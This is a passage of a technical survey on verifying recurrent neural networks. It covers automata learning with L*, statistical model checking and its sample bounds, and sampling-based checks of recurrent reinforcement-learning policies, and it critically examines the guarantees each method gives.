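| Random testing | 92 | 122 | 111 | 286,063 | – |
| Extract a DFA, then check it | 444 | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 | 319 |
| Check during learning | 21 | 109 | 11 | 28,318 | 26 |

Checking during learning was the fastest method and found short violations, which are easier to understand, but it missed at least 13 violations that random testing found.

When a violation follows a loop in the DFA, repeating the loop can produce a family of violations. One network wrongly accepted "abcee". In the learned DFA, the letters "abce" lead back to the state where they started, and the network accepted "abce" repeated $n$ times followed by "e" for every $n$ from 1 to 100. The program found such families for 81 of the 109 violations.

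The number of violations found also depended on how the random strings were drawn. With a limit of 300 seconds, drawing strings with the help of the learned DFA found 109 violations, and drawing letters at random found 94. A search that favoured strings near the network's decision threshold found only 30.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also trained seven networks to recognise contact sequences, chains of people who could have passed on an infection. The property forbade steps between people with no recorded contact. All three methods found a violation in every network. The method that extracts a DFA before checking took about 11 minutes on average, while the other two took about half a second. The DFAs learned during checking had only two states, so the violations were common enough to find with almost no learning.

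### What the random test guarantees

A report that the property holds is a statistical claim. In this section ε is not a radius but an error rate. The claim is that a random string has a probability below ε of violating the property, and δ is the risk that the claim is wrong. If the network and the proposed DFA disagreed on a share ε or more of the strings, $m$ independent draws would all miss the disagreement with probability at most

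$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \leq e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

The program may run this test many times, so it divides the risk, allowing $\delta/2$ for the first test, $\delta/4$ for the second and so on. After $n$ earlier tests, it needs

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + (n+1)\ln 2\right)$$

random strings. With ε and δ both 0.01, the first test needs 530 strings and the second 600.

In their comparison, Khmelnitsky and colleagues gave pure random testing a far larger quota of strings, $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. They set both parameters to 0.0005, which makes the quota 16.6 million strings, while the first test during learning needs 16,588. The larger quota is for estimating a failure rate to within $\varepsilon$, which is unnecessary for a test that stops at the first failure. Random testing found no violation for 16 of the 138 properties. If all 16 runs lasted the full ten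 minutes, they account for about 70 of its average 92 seconds, so the choice of formula probably explains much of its apparent slowness.

### Robustness as a property of nearby strings

To check robustness around an accepted string, the program swaps the network's accept and reject answers, so that L* learns the set of rejected strings. The property then requires that this set contain no string within $r$ edits of the original, so a violation is a nearby string that the network rejects.

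A small DFA can describe a very large neighbourhood. For up to $r$ substitutions in a string of $n$ letters, each state records how many letters the DFA has read and how many differed from the original. This takes $(n+1)(r+1)$ states, plus one for strings outside the neighbourhood. With 500 letters and five substitutions, a DFA with about 3,000 states accepts $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ strings over a two-letter alphabet. There is also a DFA for any fixed number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

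Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on four languages, using 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings from each and distances from 1 to 5. Two were simple artificial languages, where the edits were substitutions. The other two described a communication protocol and an online shop, where the edits inserted a dummy letter that did not change the correct answer. The strings had 50 to 500 letters. On the artificial languages, checking during learning took 15.7 seconds on average. Random testing took 24.0 seconds when it edited the original string directly and 32.5 seconds when it drew neighbours from a DFA.

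All the networks were 100% accurate, and every method reported all of them robust. The tests therefore measured speed but not whether a method would find a failure.

The definition is also too weak for long strings. It calls a network robust if a random string, drawn from all strings over the alphabet, has a probability below ε of being a misclassified neighbour. The random string ends after each letter with a fixed probability. Whatever that probability is, the string has exactly 50 letters at most 0.73% of the time, and this maximum is lower for greater lengths. Substitutions do not change the length, so neighbours are as long as the original input. At ε = 0.01, every network therefore meets the definition for inputs of 50 or more letters, even if it misclassifies all their neighbours.

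The guarantee would be meaningful if the random strings were drawn from the neighbourhood. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe drawing neighbours for the two random-testing methods but not for checking during learning. On the protocol and the shop, random testing took longer as the original string got longer, while checking during learning usually took 10 to 20 seconds at any length. This suggests that checking during learning did not draw neighbours, because drawing them would take longer for longer strings.

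Even with strings from the right set, the guarantee is much weaker than a certificate. Take the 20-word sentence with 12,321 variants from an earlier section, and suppose that the network misclassifies exactly one of them. If all variants are equally likely, 530 draws find it with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{12{,}321}\right)^{530} \approx 0.042$$

The test would miss the failure about 96% of the time. The guarantee still holds, because it allows up to 123 failing variants at ε = 0.01. A 99% chance of finding the single failure takes about 56,700 draws, more than four times the number of runs needed to check every variant once. A learned DFA can improve the odds of finding failures if they follow a pattern, as in the loop above, but it is little help in finding an isolated one.

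### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues apply L* directly to the set of violations, the strings that the network accepts and the property forbids. To answer a membership query, they run the network and evaluate the property on the same string. They need no model checker, and the property can be any program that returns yes or no, even one that no DFA can express. They did not test robustness, for which the violations would be the neighbours whose class changes.

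If the learned DFA accepts any string, the property is certainly false, because L* creates an accepting state only after a membership query has found a real violation. If the DFA accepts nothing, the probability of a violation is below ε with confidence $1 - \delta$, the same bound as before. This negative result comes from random testing. L*'s table contains no violation, so the proposed DFA rejects every string, and the random test finds no counterexample.

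Their experiments show that a run can miss a violation. One network had learned strings with two kinds of brackets to 99.6% accuracy. They ran the program five times at each of three settings. At least three runs per setting finished within 300 seconds, but only one is reported to have found that the network breaks the bracket rules. In another test, they trained a network on forbidden sequences of actions in an online shop, such as buying twice in a row. With ε and δ at 0.01, finding the first violation took 81 seconds on average, but one run ended after 0.002 seconds, so it probably returned the empty set.

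The method can reveal errors that a test set does not. A classifier of server logs accepted none of the abnormal logs in a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, but the program found within seconds that the classifier accepts logs containing event codes that had occurred only in abnormal logs.

Extracting a DFA first and checking it afterwards can also produce false alarms. For a cruise controller, Mayr and colleagues completed four extractions at the loosest setting, and three of the DFAs violated the rule that braking must follow acceleration. They then generated two million strings and found no rule-breaking string accepted by both the network and one of these three DFAs. Learning the violations directly gave an empty result in about 0.004 seconds.

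### The Tomita grammars

The seven Tomita grammars are a standard test for extraction. Each defines a set of strings of 0s and 1s, such as those without three 0s in a row, and a DFA needs at most five states to recognize it. Wang and colleagues extracted DFAs by recording a network's hidden states, grouping them into 3 to 15 clusters and keeping the most frequent transitions between clusters. They made 130 attempts for each pair of network and grammar.

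The best results came from second-order networks, whose cells multiply the hidden state by the input. On average, 75% of attempts gave exactly the right DFA, ranging from 50% on the third grammar to 100% on the first. On the two hardest grammars, which depend on the numbers of 0s and 1s, extraction from plain networks, GRUs and LSTMs never gave the right DFA. Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct DFA from a GRU for all seven grammars, in under two seconds each. This suggests that the clustering, rather than the GRUs, caused the earlier failures, although the networks were not the same.

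Wang and colleagues also tested robustness to single edits of 200-symbol strings. They used three grammars in which an edit often leaves the correct label unchanged, and started from strings that the network classified correctly. At most 603 strings are within one edit of each starting string, so a program can run the network on all of them. Edits that change the correct label do not count as failures.

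The second-order networks and a related type that also multiplies state and input had no failures. LSTMs were robust on 96% of the rejected strings of the third grammar and 98% of the accepted strings of the seventh. The plain network was robust on only 4% of the accepted strings of the third grammar, although it had learned short strings well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor generalisation to long strings.

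An extracted DFA is a risky substitute for the correct one. If it matched the network perfectly, it would reproduce the network's mistakes, and the check would find no failures. With a poor copy, the check could report failures that are not real. When Wang and colleagues flipped four training labels, a DFA extracted from one multiplicative network agreed with the network on only 40% of the test strings for the seventh grammar.

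### Abstract models for larger systems

L* cannot build a table for a speech recogniser because the input frames are vectors of real numbers. For very large or infinite alphabets, Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest learning register automata, which can store values and compare them with later ones.

DeepStellar, which Xiaoning Du and colleagues published in 2019, builds its model from recorded runs instead. It reduces the hidden states to a few dimensions, divides that space into a grid, and counts how often training inputs move the network from one cell to another. The model helps detect altered inputs and choose new test cases. MARBLE, from 2020, uses a probabilistic model to measure robustness. Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out that MARBLE needs access to the network's internals, while their own method needs only the network's outputs.

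An automaton built from recorded runs does not certify robustness, because two hidden states in the same grid cell may move to different cells on the same input, and an altered input may reach cells that no recorded run visited. To prove robustness with such a grid, a verifier would have to bound where the hidden states in each cell can move for every allowed input frame, using the same kinds of enclosures as the earlier sections.

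## Estimates from sampling

Statistical model checking runs the network on random members of the perturbation set and uses the share that fail to bound the failure rate, the probability that a random member changes the predicted class. The methods for learning automata end with a similar test on random strings, but statistical model checking doesn't need to learn an automaton first. It uses only the network's predictions, so it works as easily for LSTMs as for plain cells, and it tests the program as it runs, including its rounding. *SOCRATES* (2020), which presents a platform for analysing neural networks, includes the method because it applies to every model and property.

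### How many runs are enough

Let $p$ be the true failure rate and $\hat p$ the share of failures in $N$ independent runs. In this section ε is the permitted error in the estimate, and δ is the risk of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds that risk:

$$P(|\hat p - p| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

The right-hand side is at most δ if

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

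With ε and δ both 0.01, this requires 26,492 runs. The 20-word sentence from the earlier sections has only 12,321 variants, so testing every variant takes fewer than half as many runs and gives an exact answer. If exactly one variant fails, 26,492 random draws still miss it with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{12{,}321}\right)^{26{,}492} \approx 0.12$$

The estimate would be correct all the same, because one failing variant is a rate of 0.008%, well within one percentage point of zero.

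Sampling is more useful for large sets, because the number of runs required does not depend on the size of the set. A film review with $10^{31}$ variants also needs 26,492 runs.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues print this formula with the error and the risk swapped. This made no difference in their experiments, which used the same value for both. But for an error of 0.01 and a risk of 0.1, the printed formula gives 265 runs, while the correct one gives 14,979.

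A program can often stop earlier if it only has to decide whether the network is safe often enough. The SOCRATES platform uses the sequential probability ratio test, which checks after each run whether the results so far clearly favour one of two success rates. Suppose the rates are 99.5% and 98.5%, and the risk of choosing wrongly is 1% in each direction. The program accepts the higher rate once the results are 99 times as likely under it as under the lower one. This takes 455 successes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 109 to the number of successes needed. The program rejects the higher rate if the first five runs all fail. If the true rate lies between the two, the program may give either answer.

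Rare failures make Hoeffding's bound wasteful, because it does not use the fact that $p$ is small. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) relies on a Chernoff bound that does:

$$P(\hat p \geq p + \eta) \leq e^{-N\eta^2/(3p)}$$

If $p$ and the permitted overestimate $\eta$ are both 0.0001, about 138,000 runs keep the risk of exceeding $\eta$ at 1%. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's bound would require about 230 million. Because $p$ is not known in advance, the paper's algorithms adjust the bound's parameters as they sample. For networks with random weights, *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) similarly switches to a bound by Massart when the estimate is close to 0 or 1.

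Sampling can also check temporal properties. In *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2020) modelled recurrent networks as labelled transition systems and tested two networks that predict the next character of a text. Checking properties of single states usually required only a small fraction of the model, but checking temporal properties required up to 20% of all computations. A full search would take only about five times as long, so these models were small enough to check completely. Vengertsev and Sherman concluded that neither network satisfied the properties often enough to count as safe.

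### Random changes and deliberate ones

A failure rate depends on both the perturbation set and how the program samples from it. Of the 12,321 variants, 12,160 have two changed words and 160 have one. Suppose only 12 variants fail, all with one changed word. Drawing all variants with equal probability gives a failure rate of 0.1%. But if half of the altered sentences in practice have one changed word, and the 160 such variants are equally likely, the rate is 3.75%.

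Under any of these distributions, the failure rate can be low even though a failure is easy to find. For example, a classifier's score for class A might be the running total of 100 frames, each recorded as 1, while class B has a fixed score of 99.5. Every frame may change by up to 0.01. Lowering all of them by 0.01 reduces the total to 99, so class B wins. But random changes mostly cancel out. If the program draws each change uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01, the chance that the changes lower the total by 0.5 or more is below $10^{-17}$. A million samples would almost certainly contain no failure, but an attacker who follows the gradient finds one in a single step.

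Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that requirements for neural networks have to be probabilistic to express what correctness means in practice. They offer this as an informal hypothesis and predict that checking such requirements will take both sampling and symbolic methods. The argument is reasonable for sensor noise if the samples resemble the noise, but it does not help against an attacker, who picks the worst input in the set however rare it is.

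### A share of outputs

Besides the exact analysis with polyhedra described earlier, Liang and colleagues calculate what fraction of outputs satisfy a property when not all of them do. On the smallest of the three networks they tested for robustness, they let both numbers in the last of three frames fall by up to 0.1. The network was not robust, but 99.3% of the outputs satisfied the property. When both numbers could instead rise by up to 0.1, 87.0% of the outputs satisfied it.

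They call the result a probability, but their formula measures volume in the space of outputs. If $S$ is the set of outputs that the allowed inputs produce and $G$ is the set of outputs that satisfy the requirement, the result is

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(S \cap G)}{\mathrm{vol}(S)}$$

To estimate how much of the output set meets the requirement, the program draws random points from a box around the set and traces each one back through the network. It discards points that no allowed input seems to produce, then counts how many of the rest meet the requirement. The Hoeffding bound must therefore apply only to the remaining points. If the true output set fills 1% of the box, the program must draw about 100 points for each one it keeps.

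The volume of outputs can differ greatly from the chance that a random input is safe. In the running-total classifier, the margin can be anything from −0.5 to 1.5. A quarter of that range is negative, so the formula gives 75%, although a random input is almost certain to be safe. The error can also go the other way. Let a single frame $x$ vary between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

$$m = x + 98\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

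Half of the inputs are negative and give a negative margin, but the outputs run from −1 to 99, so 99% of the output range is positive. The two measures agree when the network acts on the whole input range as one invertible linear map, because such a map scales all volumes by the same factor. The network may have acted this way in the test that gave 99.3%, which had two free inputs and two scores, but Liang and colleagues do not report checking this.

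Their networks also apply ReLU to the final scores, which can map a whole region of inputs to one output. If class A scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and class B always scores 0, half of the inputs tie, which counts as a failure. These inputs all map to the same output point, which has no length, so the formula gives 100% robustness.

For increasing sequences of three numbers, Liang and colleagues report that 17.4% of outputs favour class 2 or tie. This set of inputs is unbounded, so it cannot be sampled uniformly. When the output set is also unbounded, they define the ratio of safe outputs by cutting the set off at a size $M$ and letting $M$ grow. If the outputs are all numbers from −5 upward and the positive ones are safe, the ratio is $M/(M+5)$, which approaches 1 even though the outputs from −5 to 0 are unsafe.

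### Hidden states that no history produces

Marzari and Marchesini apply sampling to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent sees only part of its surroundings, so its policy, a recurrent network, chooses each action from the current observation and a hidden state that summarises the past. They fix the observation and estimate the share of possible hidden states for which the policy picks a forbidden action. This differs from local robustness because they vary the agent's history.

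A hidden state is feasible if some history of observations and actions leads to it. A box around the feasible hidden states usually also contains infeasible ones, as it did in the toy network. A check of the policy on an infeasible state can report a failure that never occurs.

Their program, RNN-ProVe, therefore learns to recognise feasible hidden states. While the agent trains, the program records each situation the agent reaches and its hidden state there. It then trains a classifier to predict whether a hidden state is feasible in a given situation. To verify the policy, it draws hidden states at random from the whole domain, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to the forbidden action.

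The tests used policies with GRU cells on two tasks. In one, an agent crosses a grid and must not choose a move that leads to a collision. In the other, two agents must both push when they stand in front of a box. The table gives the violation rates estimated from a million draws.

| Task | GRU units | All hidden states | Accepted hidden states | Stated error (points) | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
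| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.00 | 1.43% |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 | 13.01% |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 | No answer in 45 minutes |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | – | 1.18% | 1.76 | – |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | – | 1.73% | 2.12 | – |

The last column comes from a method that Marzari and Marchesini built on the linear bounds of Ko and colleagues. That method took 216 seconds on the smallest grid and 1,051 seconds on the next, while RNN-ProVe took under 0.05 seconds on every task, excluding the time to train the classifier. In the 8 × 8 grid, the violations were concentrated in particular cells near obstacles, and the agents' average reward did not reveal them.

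For the 16 × 16 grid, the stated error is larger than the estimate, so the guarantee allows a true rate of up to 3.4%. In box pushing, the program reports the rate of the worse agent, but the chance that at least one of the two agents misbehaves may be up to twice as high.

### Counting is harder than deciding

Marzari and Marchesini show that computing the exact volume of the violating hidden states is #P-hard. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, while problems in NP involve only deciding whether one exists. The argument extends the translation of logical formulas into networks from the section on decidability. The observation is fixed, the cell runs for one step, and the hidden state encodes the truth values of the variables. If every satisfying assignment takes up a region of the same small volume, dividing the total violating volume by the volume of one region gives the number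 of satisfying assignments. A fast method for computing volumes would therefore count the solutions of any such formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has one.

Sampling avoids this difficulty because it only estimates a proportion, which is an easier problem. If just one of the $2^{50}$ assignments to a formula with 50 variables satisfies it, an estimate with an error of one percentage point can't distinguish that formula from one with no satisfying assignment. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations require very many samples, and note that listing all the feasible histories may be better for very small problems.

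### A guarantee that rests on a learned test

The stated error is the sum of the classifier's error rate on held-out examples, the uncertainty in that rate, and the sampling error of the final estimate. If the error rate is 1% and the other two are two percentage points each, the total is five percentage points. At 99.9% confidence, this requires about 10,400 held-out examples and the same number of accepted hidden states.

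Adding the parts in this way assumes that the classifier is as accurate on the random hidden states as on the held-out examples. Hoeffding's inequality does not justify this assumption, because it applies only to new examples drawn in the same way as the held-out ones.

Even if the error rate did carry over, it could affect the result much more than the guarantee allows. In the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier's error rate was 1.64%, which would mean 16,400 mistakes in a million draws. The classifier accepted only 127,015 hidden states. If all the mistakes were infeasible states that it accepted, they would make up 13% of the sample.

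The theorem also treats the violation rate among accepted hidden states, which the program measures, as a share of the whole domain. In the 8 × 8 grid, the classifier accepted 11% of the draws, and 13.37% of those led to violations. That is about 1.5% of the domain, almost 12 percentage points below the measured rate, while the stated error is 1.05 points. The 13.37% still makes sense as a rate among accepted states, but the theorem does not prove its accuracy.

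Volume is also a problematic measure because the feasible hidden states up to any given length have none. The tasks have finitely many observations and actions, so a fixed starting state allows finitely many histories of each length. The resulting hidden states are separate points, and a uniform draw would almost never hit one. The classifier must therefore be accepting hidden states that resemble the recorded ones.

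The best evidence for the learned classifier comes from the 4 × 4 grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could also use an exact feasibility test. With the linear-bound method, the exact test gave a violation rate of 1.44% and the learned classifier gave 1.43%. The close agreement on the 8 × 8 grid is weaker evidence, because both methods used the same learned classifier there and would share its mistakes.

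One could avoid the learned test by running the finished policy many times and checking its action whenever it reaches the situation of interest. Every hidden state would then be feasible, and Hoeffding's inequality would apply directly if one visit were chosen at random from each independent run. The resulting rate would describe the histories that those runs produce, so rare histories would have little effect on it. Sampling for local robustness already produces only feasible hidden states, because each draw is a complete input sequence from which the network computes them.
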